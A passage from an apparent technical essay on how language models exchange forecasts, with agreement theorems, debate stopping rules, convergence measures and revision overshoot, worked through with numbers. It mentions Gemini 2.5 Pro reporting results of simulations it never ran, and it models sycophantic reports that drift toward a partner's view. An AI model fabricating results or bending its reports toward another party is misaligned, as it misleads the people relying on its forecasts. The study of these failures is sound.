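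Under this condition, each large disagreement improves accuracy. In the example, the forecast of 0.50 has an average squared error of 0.25 and the reply of 0.70 has one of 0.21, so the reply lowers the error by 0.04, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. If forecasts still differ by more than ε in more than a share δ of the cases, a round lowers the average squared error over all cases by about ε²δ. Since the error can't fall below zero, all but a share δ of the conversations must reach agreement within about 1/(ε²δ) rounds. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds.

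This is Aaronson's bound under much weaker assumptions. But it is a worst case, and most experiments with language models stop after two or three rounds. The full expression is 1/(ε²δ − β), where β is a penalty for imperfect calibration that shrinks as the record of cases grows.

The theorem also gives a minimum gain in accuracy. If at least a share δ of the conversations reach round k, the average squared error is at least k(ε²δ − β) lower than that of either side's first predictions. With ε = δ = 0.1 and a negligible β, the minimum gain over ten rounds is 0.01 in Brier score, about as much as Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups gained from a single revision.

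Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for turning any model into one that approximately satisfies the condition. It needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) past cases, or a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1, because the guarantee must hold even if an adversary chooses the cases. Testing for the condition also takes a lot of data. Sorting each side's forecasts into ten ranges gives 100 combinations, so Schneider and Schramm's 202 questions would average about two per combination.

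Conversation calibration does not solve the problem in the parliament example. Alice and Bob each predict 0.5 and the bill becomes law half the time, so both are perfectly calibrated, and the conversation ends at once because they agree.

### When exchanging predictions pools information

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies when two parties who exchange only predictions end up as accurate as a predictor with access to both parties' information. It compares their final predictions with those of the best predictor in some class, such as linear functions (weighted sums) of everything the two parties observe.

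Their guarantee has two main requirements. When cases are grouped by the latest pair of predictions, each party's predictions must be at least as accurate within each group as any predictor in that party's class. The classes must also satisfy a "weak learning" condition: whenever some predictor using both parties' information beats a constant forecast, some predictor using only one party's information must also beat it, if only slightly. If both requirements are met, then over a long enough series of cases the final predictions have an average squared error at most negligibly higher than that of the best joint predictor.

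Linear functions with bounded weights satisfy the weak learning condition. So when ideal Bayesians agree, their prediction is at least as accurate as the best such function of their combined information, whatever the prior. In the parliament example, whether two versions match is not a linear function of the versions, and the best linear predictor also gives 0.5. The guarantee still holds, but it ensures no more accuracy than always predicting 0.5.

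The same work is relevant to whether an exchange can do better than an independent aggregate. Collina, Gupta and colleagues proved that in some cases no formula applied to the two first predictions can match the pooled information, even though the best predictors are all linear. In an invented example, a candidate's true lead is +2 or −2 points, and a poll adds an error of +2 or −2, with all combinations equally likely. Alice sees the poll and Bob knows the error. If the poll shows a tie, Alice gives the candidate a 0.5 chance of winning. Bob also gives 0.5, because he knows nothing about the lead itself. No formula can recover the winner from those two predictions, although subtracting the error from the poll result would reveal it.

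But suppose Bob hears Alice's 0.5 before he answers again. He can infer that the poll showed a tie, because any other result would have made her certain. If he knows that the error was +2, the true lead must be −2, so he changes his forecast to 0. If the exchange had stopped because both first forecasts were 0.5, he would not have made this correction.

### Settling disagreements with data

In all of these procedures, forecasters treat each other's predictions as evidence. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes a different procedure, in which a disagreement only prompts a check against outcomes. It applies to two models that make many similar forecasts, such as whether each patient in a group will develop a disease, and to people who accept the same data on outcomes.

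The procedure collects the cases on which the two forecasts differ by more than ε and splits them by whether the first model's forecast is higher or lower. Within each group, the models' average forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one average must be off by more than ε/2, and the data show which one. The procedure then shifts that model's forecasts for the whole group by the size of its error and checks for remaining disagreements.

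For example, suppose that in 20% of cases, model A's forecasts average 0.80, model B's average 0.60, and the event happens 55% of the time. A's average is too high by 0.25, so the procedure lowers each of A's forecasts in these cases by that amount. A's Brier score over all cases improves by 0.20 × 0.25², or 0.0125.

As long as the models' predictions differ by more than ε on at least a share α of cases, each correction improves one model's Brier score by at least αε²/16. If ε and α are both 0.1 and the initial Brier scores are 0.2, the process ends within 6,400 corrections, and the models then differ by more than 0.1 on fewer than 10% of cases. For this result to carry over to new cases, the process needs on the order of 1/(α³ε²) cases with known outcomes, or 100,000 here, ignoring logarithmic factors.

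Persuasive but wrong arguments are the main way debates spoil correct answers, but they have no effect on this procedure. It can only correct how a model forecasts a class of events whose outcomes are available, so it can't settle a dispute about a single event that hasn't happened yet. Roth and colleagues also stress that it guarantees agreement, not truth. It stops once the two models agree, even if a third model could forecast better than either.

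### Exchanging probabilities or only answers

Many debates between language models pass on answers without probabilities. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, showed how much information this can lose. In their example, chance sets three signs, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each to +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability of "yes" is

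0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

The first term after 0.5 depends only on what Alice sees, but the other two require information from both. Suppose the signs are +1, −1 and +1. The probability is then 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so the better answer is "no". In the table, the excess squared loss is the forecast's expected squared error minus that of someone who sees all three signs, averaged over every combination of signs.

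| Round | Speaker | Probability stated | Excess squared loss | Answer if only answers are exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.50 | 0.0725 | None |
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | 0.0325 | Yes |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |

Alice begins with 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70 because the terms with Bob's sign average out to zero. Bob infers from her prediction that b₁ is +1 and subtracts 0.15, which gives 0.55. Alice can then infer that b₂ is −1, which gives her the sign of the last term. The excess loss at each point is the sum of the squares of the weights not yet used, so it starts at 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0725 and falls to zero.

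When they exchange only answers, Bob says "yes" whichever sign he sees, because his probability is either 0.85 or 0.55. Alice learns nothing from his answer, so her probability stays at 0.70 and the excess loss remains at 0.0325. In a quarter of all cases, the final answer differs from the one the full information supports.

#### Overconfident and sycophantic reports

This works only if the stated probabilities are the right ones. Shi and colleagues model a distorted report as

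report = 0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(q − 0.5),

where p is the probability the speaker should state and q is the one the other side has just stated. If c is above 1, the speaker is overconfident, and if it is below 1, the speaker is underconfident. A positive λ pulls the report toward the other side's view whatever the speaker's own evidence, which is a simple model of sycophancy.

In the example, suppose Bob has c = 0.8 and λ = 1. Instead of 0.55, he reports 0.5 + 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.74. Alice knows an honest Bob would report either 0.55 or 0.85. Because 0.74 is closer to 0.85, she wrongly concludes that b₂ is +1 and ends with a probability of 0.95 instead of the correct 0.45.

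Data from past exchanges can be used to correct this distortion. If Bob always distorts in this way, then after Alice says 0.70, he reports 0.74 when the event has a 55% chance and 0.98 when it has an 85% chance. Shi and colleagues fit a function that returns the observed frequency of the outcome, given the current report and the other side's previous forecast. With enough data, it turns 0.74 back into 0.55. The previous forecast is needed because the size of the sycophantic pull depends on it. If c were zero, Bob would only be echoing Alice, and no correction could recover what he knew.

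#### Results with language models

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on small mazes in which each of two agents saw half of the cells. The agents exchanged messages about the next move for four rounds, and an attempt succeeded only if every move was right. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, and each made ten attempts at 30 mazes.

Three of the models did no better when they stated probabilities than when they stated their preferred move, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better. Correcting the probabilities with functions fitted on 100 other mazes at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds for all four models, and the corrected reports were much closer to conversation calibration.

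Part of this gain comes from the maze's layout. The start was always at the top left and the exit at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A simple rule replaces the model's forecast with even chances of down and right whenever the model favors up or left. This rule did about as well as the fitted correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds.

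Passing on an agent's full response, including its reasoning, brought success close to zero for both models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano could handle the task itself, as it solved over 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. The result shows that longer messages are not always more useful, though it may not apply to forecasting, where an argument can convey a fact in one sentence.

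Li and colleagues' InfoDelphi experiment suggests the opposite about sharing probabilities. With shared documents, copies of GPT-5.4-mini forecast better when they exchanged arguments without probabilities. The two findings are compatible if the copies moved toward one another's probabilities without working out what evidence lay behind them. Probabilities may mislead listeners who use them this way, even though they help those who can interpret them.

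### How far language models meet the assumptions

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models can apply Bayes' rule to evidence in a prompt. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model a prior, the exact probabilities of every possible result, and the results so far. The model then had to state the probability of each class.

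Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested were far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal forecaster that chose its own experiments. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it were almost exactly right, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal forecaster throughout.

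A harder version had no exact formula and required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With Python, its estimates were close to the correct probabilities.

A capable model can therefore do the arithmetic that the agreement theorems require when given the numbers. In a debate about a real event, the model has to estimate for itself how much more likely it would be to hear a given argument if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. These tests don't measure how well it does that.

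Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models gave consistent probabilities to related future events in politics, technology and other areas. For example, it is inconsistent to give 60% and 50% to two outcomes that can't both happen. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and test. When they asked the related questions in one chat, the inconsistent share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

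This weakens the case for treating copies of a model as forecasters with a common prior. The copies have the same training, but in a debate each usually works in its own chat, and its statements there may be inconsistent with another copy's. There is less reason to expect models from different developers to start from the same prior, though they may also learn more from each other.

The assumption of honest reports fails in debates with an assigned opponent, so the other side can't learn from the opponent's stated probability the way Alice and Bob learn from each other's.

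The theorems also assume that the forecasters have private information to exchange. Copies of a model that have read the same documents have little private information, apart from details that one noticed and another missed. If their first forecasts differ mainly because models generate words partly at random, the theorems give no reason to expect discussion to produce a more accurate forecast than averaging would.

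## Rules for deciding that an exchange has converged

Two ideal forecasters can repeat the same numbers while they are still learning from each other, and they can agree immediately without pooling what they know. Steady or matching predictions therefore don't prove that an exchange is finished. But whoever runs the exchange has to stop it at some point, usually without knowing the right answer.

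The simplest rule fixes the number of rounds in advance. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but uses as much on easy questions as on hard ones. Agreement rules stop the exchange when the models give the same answer or nearly the same probability. Stability rules stop it when a chosen measure stops changing, such as each model's prediction, the gap between two predictions or the split of votes in a panel. Statistical tests add up evidence across rounds until the total crosses a limit set by the acceptable error rate. Other rules use questions with known answers to estimate how reliable similar predictions have been. Many systems combine several of these rules.

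### EVINCE's loop

Chang's EVINCE judges convergence by agreement, stability and the quality of the arguments. It handles questions with several possible answers, such as which disease explains a patient's symptoms. The first model argues for a ranked list of answers with a confidence for each, and the second argues against it and gives its own list. The program then records the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of confidences, the mutual information between the models' answers, and a score for the arguments from a separate prompt called CRIT.

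The models then take turns replying, and each prompt states the current contentiousness level. The program lowers that level from 90% as the distance shrinks and the mutual information levels off, so that the models move from challenging each other to strengthening the best-supported answers. The loop stops when the distance rises or changes by no more than a small tolerance, when the mutual information or argument score falls, or when the exchange reaches the maximum number of rounds.

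The loop would never start if run exactly as printed. Before the first check, the program stores the distance between the two opening predictions as the "old" distance, then compares it with the current distance, which is the same number. The change is zero, so the test fails before either model has replied. The change test only makes sense after the first exchange.

A rule that stops the loop when the size of the gap between two models' forecasts stays the same can stop it while the forecasts are still changing. If the forecasts rise from 0.50 and 0.53 to 0.58 and 0.61, the gap stays at 0.03 and the loop stops, although both forecasts are still rising. The loop also stops if the models swap positions, from 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.70 and 0.30. Checking how much each model's forecast changed would catch both cases.

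At the end, the program averages the two final predictions, weighted by their CRIT scores. CRIT scores can also reorder a single model's answers. If a model gives three diseases 50%, 30% and 20%, and the arguments for them score 50%, 100% and 50%, the adjusted confidences are about 38%, 46% and 15%. The second disease moves into first place because its argument scored higher. This reordering improves the prediction only if CRIT gives higher scores to arguments for the right answer.

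Averaging can also make the better model's prediction worse. Suppose the true probabilities are 90% and 10%. If one model predicts exactly these and the other predicts 50% and 50%, an equal average gives 70% and 30%. Averaging guarantees only that the result's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is no greater than the average of the two models' divergences.

### What the measures capture

Wasserstein distance is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, where each movement is measured as the amount moved times the distance it travels. For a yes-or-no forecast, this is the gap between the two probabilities of "yes". For diagnoses, someone has to choose the distance between each pair of diseases. The table shows one of Chang's example debates, with the Wasserstein distance calculated as if any two different diagnoses were one unit apart.

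| Round | GPT-4 | Gemini | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dengue 60%, chikungunya 25%, Zika 15% | Viral infection 60%, autoimmune disease 20%, bacterial infection 15% | 1.00 |
| 2 | Dengue 60%, chikungunya 25%, Zika 15% | Dengue 50%, chikungunya 30%, viral infection 20% | 0.25 |
| 3 | Dengue 60%, chikungunya 35%, Zika 5% | Dengue 60%, chikungunya 35%, Zika 5% | 0.00 |

The opening distance overstates the disagreement, because dengue, chikungunya and Zika are all viral infections. If "viral infection" were 0.2 units from each, the opening distance would be about 0.49.

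The recorded diagnosis was dengue, so Gemini moved toward the right answer, but the final distance of zero is weak evidence about the other probabilities. GPT-4 described its last adjustment as arbitrary without new information, and Gemini adopted the same figures even though the moderator had told it to maintain its original stance.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of P log(P/Q) over the possible answers, is the extra log loss from using forecast Q when P is correct. It depends on which forecast comes first, and it is infinite if any answer has zero probability under Q but not under P. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by averaging the two forecasts' Kullback-Leibler divergences from their midpoint. Cross entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the entropy, or uncertainty, of P. The table compares two pairs of yes-or-no forecasts.

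| Measure | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.99 and 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler, higher forecast as P | 0.13 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Kullback-Leibler, lower forecast as P | 0.15 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.035 bits | 0.089 bits |
| Cross entropy, higher forecast as P | 0.85 bits | 0.36 bits |

The forecasts in both pairs differ by 20 points, but the divergences are larger near certainty, as log loss would be. Each measure therefore needs its own tolerance. Cross entropy is a poor test of agreement because it is above zero even for identical forecasts, unless they are certain.

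Mutual information measures how much one model's answer helps predict the other's, so it is unsuitable as a test of agreement. If model B gives "hepatitis C" whenever model A gives "hepatitis B", and "hepatitis B" whenever model A gives "hepatitis C", their mutual information is at its maximum although they never agree.

The mutual information condition is also hard to apply in practice, because mutual information describes a pattern across many cases and can't be calculated from one pair of predictions. Chang computes it from the models' top answers over the whole set of cases. Someone with a single question would have to drop the condition or run a batch of other questions alongside it.

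### The diagnosis study

Chang tested EVINCE on 304 distinct cases from a public dataset of symptoms and diagnoses, using models that are now long out of date. A prediction scored 1 if the recorded disease came first in its list, one-half if it came second, and so on. GPT-4 scored 82.8% alone and Claude 3 scored 79.5%. Together they scored 87.5%, and the gain over GPT-4 equals full credit on about 14 more cases.

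In the September 2026 version, Chang lists the controls the study lacked. It had only one run and no confidence intervals. No single model received as many calls as the pair, so a vote among one model's repeated answers might have done as well. Chang did not vary the contentiousness schedule, compare the CRIT weighting with a plain average, or count repaired and corrupted answers. Some of the dataset's diagnoses may also be wrong. One was jaundice, which is a symptom of hepatitis, the disease both models ranked first.

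The distance between the models fell over the rounds, and normalized mutual information between GPT-4 and Claude rose by 14%. These results show that the models converged, but not that the loop stopped at a good point. Chang's proposed follow-up includes a debate with a fixed number of rounds, but that version also drops the contentiousness schedule and CRIT, so it would not isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

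For a second study, on bias in news articles, Chang used two copies of GPT-4 because Claude tended to change its predictions easily. When a model does this, the distance between the two models' predictions falls quickly, whether or not the other model is right.

### A sequential test

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, a judge model reads the latest positions and gives a consensus score, s, between 0 and 1. The test compares how likely that score is in a debate that has converged, f₁(s), with how likely it is in one that has not, f₀(s). It keeps a running total:

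Λ = log[f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)] + log[f₁(s₂)/f₀(s₂)] + …

The user chooses α, the acceptable chance of wrongly declaring convergence, and β, the acceptable chance of wrongly ruling it out. The exchange counts as converged when Λ reaches log((1 − β)/α) and as not converged when Λ falls to log(β/(1 − α)). If both error rates are 5%, the limits are about +2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to odds of 19 to 1. The debate continues while Λ is between the limits, for at most eight rounds.

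In one of Morandi's simulated settings, scores average 0.67 in converged debates and 0.37 in others. A first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total, so the debate stops immediately. A first score of 0.60 adds 0.895, so the debate continues. If the next score is 0.70, it adds 2.143, which brings the total to 3.04 and ends the debate after two rounds.

The error rates hold only if the scores are independent given whether the debate has converged. Scores from real rounds are not independent, because each model has read what the others said before. Suppose the models just repeat their positions and the judge gives 0.60 every time. The total rises by 0.895 per round and crosses the limit in round four, although the last three rounds contained nothing new. The test also assumes that a debate is either converged or not converged throughout, but a debate is meant to move from one state to the other.

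Morandi used simulations to measure how correlation between scores in consecutive rounds affects the two error rates. Both were below 2% with no correlation and rose to about 7%, above the 5% target, at a correlation of 0.6. The simulations did not include debates that changed state partway through.

Morandi then ran the test on real debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 also acting as the judge. Each task had 200 questions, a few of which produced no usable answer.

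| Procedure | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote after one round | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. On GSM8K, the test used far fewer calls than five rounds of debate, but the one-round vote used fewer still. On MMLU, debate with the test ran to the eight-round maximum on 99.5% of questions and cost more than twice as much as the fixed debate.

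The reason is that Morandi calibrated the test for these debates to detect correctness, with f₁ describing scores when the final answer was right and f₀ describing scores when it was wrong. On GSM8K, the average score was 0.85 for right answers and 0.38 for wrong ones. On MMLU, it was 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones. The MMLU scores reflected whether the models agreed, not whether they were right, so they gave no evidence that would move Λ toward either limit.

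Morandi regards this as a useful warning that the judge's score contains no information about correctness. A user could get the same warning from the calibration questions without running eight rounds. But each calibration set had only 40 questions. At the accuracies in the table, a set would contain two or three wrong answers on MMLU and probably one or none on GSM8K, which is too few to estimate f₀ reliably.

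Morandi also simulated simpler rules, including a stability rule that stopped when the score changed by at most 0.05. With half of the simulated debates converged and half not, the stability rule classified 50.1% of them correctly, which is no better than chance, compared with 98.3% for the sequential test. This comparison is unfair to the stability rule because the simulation drew each score independently. A small change between two scores therefore gave no information about convergence, although it might in a real debate.

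### Stopping when one answer remains

*From Debate to Decision* describes a rule that ends the exchange when only one answer is still plausible, judging by how the same models performed on earlier questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B each gave a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions. They revised these probabilities three times after reading summaries of one another's responses, and a program averaged them after each round.

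To decide which options are plausible, the researchers ran the same debates on calibration questions with known answers. For each question they recorded one minus the average probability of the right answer, so a high number means the models gave the right answer little probability. With 99 calibration questions and an accepted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these numbers. In general, with n questions and an accepted miss rate of α, the threshold is the number with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

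Suppose the threshold is 0.74. On a new question, the prediction set includes every option with an average probability of at least 26%. If the averages are 70%, 20% and 10%, one option remains and the system can act on it. If they are 50%, 35% and 15%, two remain, so the models debate for another round, or a person decides if no rounds are left.

This technique is called conformal prediction. It guarantees that, on average, at least 95% of prediction sets will contain the right answer, even if the models' stated probabilities are poorly calibrated. The guarantee requires the new questions to resemble the calibration questions closely enough that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. In the experiments, between 93.0% and 97.6% of the sets contained the right answer, depending on the subject and round.

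#### How often consensus was wrong

A debate that stops at unanimity can end on a wrong answer. In the experiments on MMLU-Pro, the models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. By the final round, they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these, or 23.9%. The table shows how often this happened in some subjects, and how often the final prediction set included more than one option, which marked a consensus as doubtful.

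| Subject | Disputed questions ending in wrong consensus | Wrong consensuses flagged | Right consensuses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 24.0% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Physics | 16.0% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 23.9% | 81.9% | 31.9% |

In law, the average set contained 6.9 of the ten options, so the rule flagged almost every consensus and hardly separated right ones from wrong ones. In mathematics, the models were usually right, and the rule did not flag most of the few wrong consensuses. The rule was most useful in subjects such as physics, where it flagged most of the wrong consensuses and few of the right ones.

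Answers were more accurate on questions where the rule stopped early. In law, 90.0% of the answers it accepted before the final round were correct, compared with 67.9% of those accepted by consensus. But over all four rounds, the rule accepted an answer on only 6.2% of law questions, while consensus did so on 87.7%. *From Debate to Decision* attributes the difference in accuracy to selection rather than better reasoning.

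A much simpler rule, which accepted an answer only if its average probability was at least 95%, did nearly as well as the conformal method. It flagged 79.4% of wrong consensuses and 26.8% of right ones. The conformal method's main advantages are its coverage guarantee and the list of remaining options it gives a human reviewer.

#### Why the guarantee stops at fixed rounds

The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance. Stopping at the first single-answer set means choosing the round based on the results, and the exchange may end in a round where that answer is wrong.

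Suppose the sets miss the right answer on 5% of questions in each of four rounds, but on different questions each time. Every round meets its 95% target. But if each miss occurs in the first round where that question's set contains only one answer, stopping there gives a wrong answer on 20% of questions. One safe correction is to allow a miss rate of only 1.25% per round, which keeps the total from exceeding 5% but makes the sets larger and the debates longer.

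In engineering, answers were less reliable when the exchange stopped later. When only one answer remained before any exchange, it was right 96.9% of the time. When this first happened in the first, second or third round, the figures were 96.6%, 84.6% and 70.0%, although the last is based on only about ten questions.

Coverage can also hide errors in a single round. If 40% of questions have single-answer sets and all the misses are among them, a 5% overall miss rate means that 12.5% of those single answers are wrong.

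This rule can show when an answer is safe to act on, but it has another limitation for real forecasts, because a forecast can be as accurate as possible while the event remains uncertain. If every event in the calibration set had a 70% chance of happening, predicting only "yes" would miss 30% of outcomes. A 95% target would therefore require keeping both "yes" and "no", and the exchange would never stop early, even if the models had stated exactly 70% from the start.

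### Swapped answers, stable beliefs and split votes

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses two counters to detect debates that have stopped making progress. Two different models answer independently, and the process ends if they agree. Otherwise, they criticize each other's reasoning. One counter tracks consecutive rounds in which the models swap answers, and the other tracks rounds in which both keep their conflicting answers. The debate ends when either counter reaches two.

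The debate stops if the two models swap answers twice, going from A and B to B and A and back again. Liu and colleagues don't treat this as convergence. They bring in more models for a weighted vote, and some of these answer without seeing the debate. Applying the swap test to probabilities would require a tolerance, since two models rarely trade exactly the same numbers.

*SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies a stability rule to beliefs about competing labels, such as whether "Amazon" in a sentence names a person or an organization. For each label, the program keeps a distribution over how well supported the label is and updates that distribution after each attack. The debate stops when the average squared Hellinger distance between the old and new distributions falls below 0.02. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The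 debate also stops if one label has more than a 75% chance of being better supported than the other, or after three rounds.

Stability accounted for 60% to 88% of early stops when the task was naming people, places and other entities. But the distributions tend to settle whatever the models argue, because each round's evidence is added to a growing total. Suppose a label starts with 0.6 units of evidence for it and 0.6 against, and every round adds half a unit to each side. The evidence stays evenly balanced, but the squared distance falls from 0.033 after the first round to 0.012 after the second, so the program counts the belief as stable.

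For larger panels, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, measured how widely the votes were spread. Stance entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of models that support each answer. It is zero when the vote is unanimous. A debate stops when the entropy falls below

H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n)),

where n is the number of models and H_max is the entropy when every option has equal support. The threshold rises with the size of the panel, so larger panels can stop with more disagreement.

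With four options and three models, the entropy threshold is 0.69 bits. A 2–1 split has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so only a unanimous vote ends the debate. With seven models and the same four options, the threshold is 1.25 bits. A 4–3 split (0.99 bits) ends the debate but a 4–2–1 split (1.38 bits) does not, although the leading answer is further ahead in the 4–2–1 split. With seven models and ten options, the threshold is 2.08 bits, so even a 3–2–2 split (1.56 bits), in which no answer has a majority, ends the debate.

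This rule generated the fewest tokens on multiple-choice questions, probably partly because it can stop without a majority. It also had the highest accuracy of the rules on MMLU-Pro with seven models. Seven copies of Qwen-2.5 reached 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for one copy. Bilgin and colleagues tested statistical significance against a single model but not between stopping rules, and each dataset had only 100 questions. On MMLU with five models, waiting for unanimity worked best for some models. On yes-or-no questions about contracts, a single model did better than debate.

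Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, look for stability across a whole set of cases. After each round, they count how many judges in each panel gave the correct verdict. They fit a mixture of two distributions to these counts, which allows separate peaks for panels that mostly succeed and panels that mostly fail. They then compare the fitted distributions from consecutive rounds using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and stop when the fit has stabilized.

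Counting correct verdicts requires an answer key, so the method as described can't be used to decide when to stop on a new question. It could help in choosing a number of rounds based on past cases. The count can also stay the same while individual panels change their verdicts, for example if one panel corrects its verdict and another changes a correct verdict to a wrong one.

### Models that share the same error

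Suppose two models both give 80% to the same wrong answer. The Wasserstein distance between them is zero, and so are both divergences. Their votes are unanimous, a judge scoring consensus would give them nearly the maximum, and they have nothing to dispute in another round. Chang now cites this as a reason not to treat convergence as success, since the formula for repairs and corruptions does not include the distance between two models.

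Calibration against known answers helps only if the models are less confident in shared errors than in right answers. In mathematics, the conformal rule caught 4 of the 35 cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer. In the other 31, the models were apparently as confident as when they were right.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how often several models make the same mistake. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 answered the same questions without seeing one another's work. All four gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA science questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, but on none of 60 competition math problems.

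In Liu's model, this rate is the chance that all the models are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they then all give the same wrong answer. If four models are all wrong together on 30% of questions, and each then has a 60% chance of giving the most common wrong answer, they all give it on 0.30 × 0.6⁴, or 3.9%, of questions. Adding models would lower the rate, but only slowly if almost all of them are very likely to make the same mistake.

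The MMLU-Pro figure may be too high for models working at their best. The panel's most common answer was right on only 46% of those questions, while debate followed by a vote scored between 67% and 94% in the eight subjects that *From Debate to Decision* covers. In that experiment, 117 of the 4,158 questions (2.8%) began with unanimous agreement and ended in a wrong consensus.

The other 469 wrong consensuses came from questions on which the models had first disagreed. Flagging every question with an initial disagreement would have caught 80% of the wrong consensuses, almost as many as the conformal rule, but it would also have flagged about 40% of the right ones. If the first answers are kept, this check can still be applied after the models have converged, though it misses the 117 wrong consensuses in which they agreed from the start.

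## Overshoot: revising further than the argument warrants

Stopping rules track whether forecasts are still changing, but not whether they changed by the right amount. Suppose a model answers a two-option question and gives its answer a probability of 0.75. An opponent that is right 70% of the time on such questions then picks the other option. The opponent would disagree 30% of the time if the model's answer were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong, so Bayes' rule multiplies the model's odds of 3 to 1 by 3/7. The new odds are 9 to 7, a probability of 0.5625, so the model should become much less confident but keep its answer.

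A model that drops to 0.30 has overshot even if its answer turns out to be wrong, because overshoot is measured against the justified posterior, not the outcome.

The figure of 0.5625 assumes that the model and its opponent make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that out of 100 questions, both are right on 65, only the model is right on 10, only the opponent is right on 5, and both are wrong on 20. The model is still right 75% of the time and the opponent 70%, but when they disagree, the model is right in 10 of 15 cases. The justified posterior is then 0.67, so an objection from a model with similar training may warrant a smaller revision than that model's accuracy suggests.

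### How much overshoot is tolerable

Let p be the first probability and q the justified posterior, and suppose the model moves k times the justified distance, to p + k(q − p). Its squared error relative to q is

(k − 1)²(q − p)².

A model that ignores the argument has k = 0 and a squared error of (q − p)². Revising multiplies this error by (k − 1)², so it reduces the error only when k is between 0 and 2. The squared error is also the expected Brier penalty for stating a probability other than q. The table applies the formula to the example.

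| k | New probability | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.469 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.035 |
| 2.5 | 0.281 | 0.079 |

A model can overshoot by a fair amount and still improve its prediction. A revision one and a half times as large as it should be still gives three-quarters of the benefit of a perfect one.

The limit of 2 applies only to the Brier score. Log loss penalizes overshooting toward certainty more heavily. If a model moves from 0.60 to 0.90 when 0.75 is justified, k is 2 and the expected Brier score is the same as if it had stayed at 0.60, but the expected log loss is 0.092 above the minimum, compared with 0.050 for staying.

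An average k near 1 doesn't guarantee good revisions. Suppose k is 3 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, and the justified distance is the same on every question. The average k is then 1, but the revised forecasts have four times the squared error of the original ones.

### Models that overreact to opposing advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models' revisions with the ones Bayes' rule would give. They asked each model which of two figures was a city's latitude. In a second prompt, they told it that an adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same option or the other one. In a neutral condition, they hid the adviser's choice. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its answers and stated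 accuracy.

They also either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answer letters, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. This let them measure the model's initial confidence without showing the model a record of it, which would be impossible with a human subject.

The main tests used Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 questions per condition. Smaller tests used other models, and all of these models are now out of date. The ratios in the table are the observed change in confidence divided by the Bayesian change when the first answer was hidden. The last two columns show how often opposing advice made the model switch answers.

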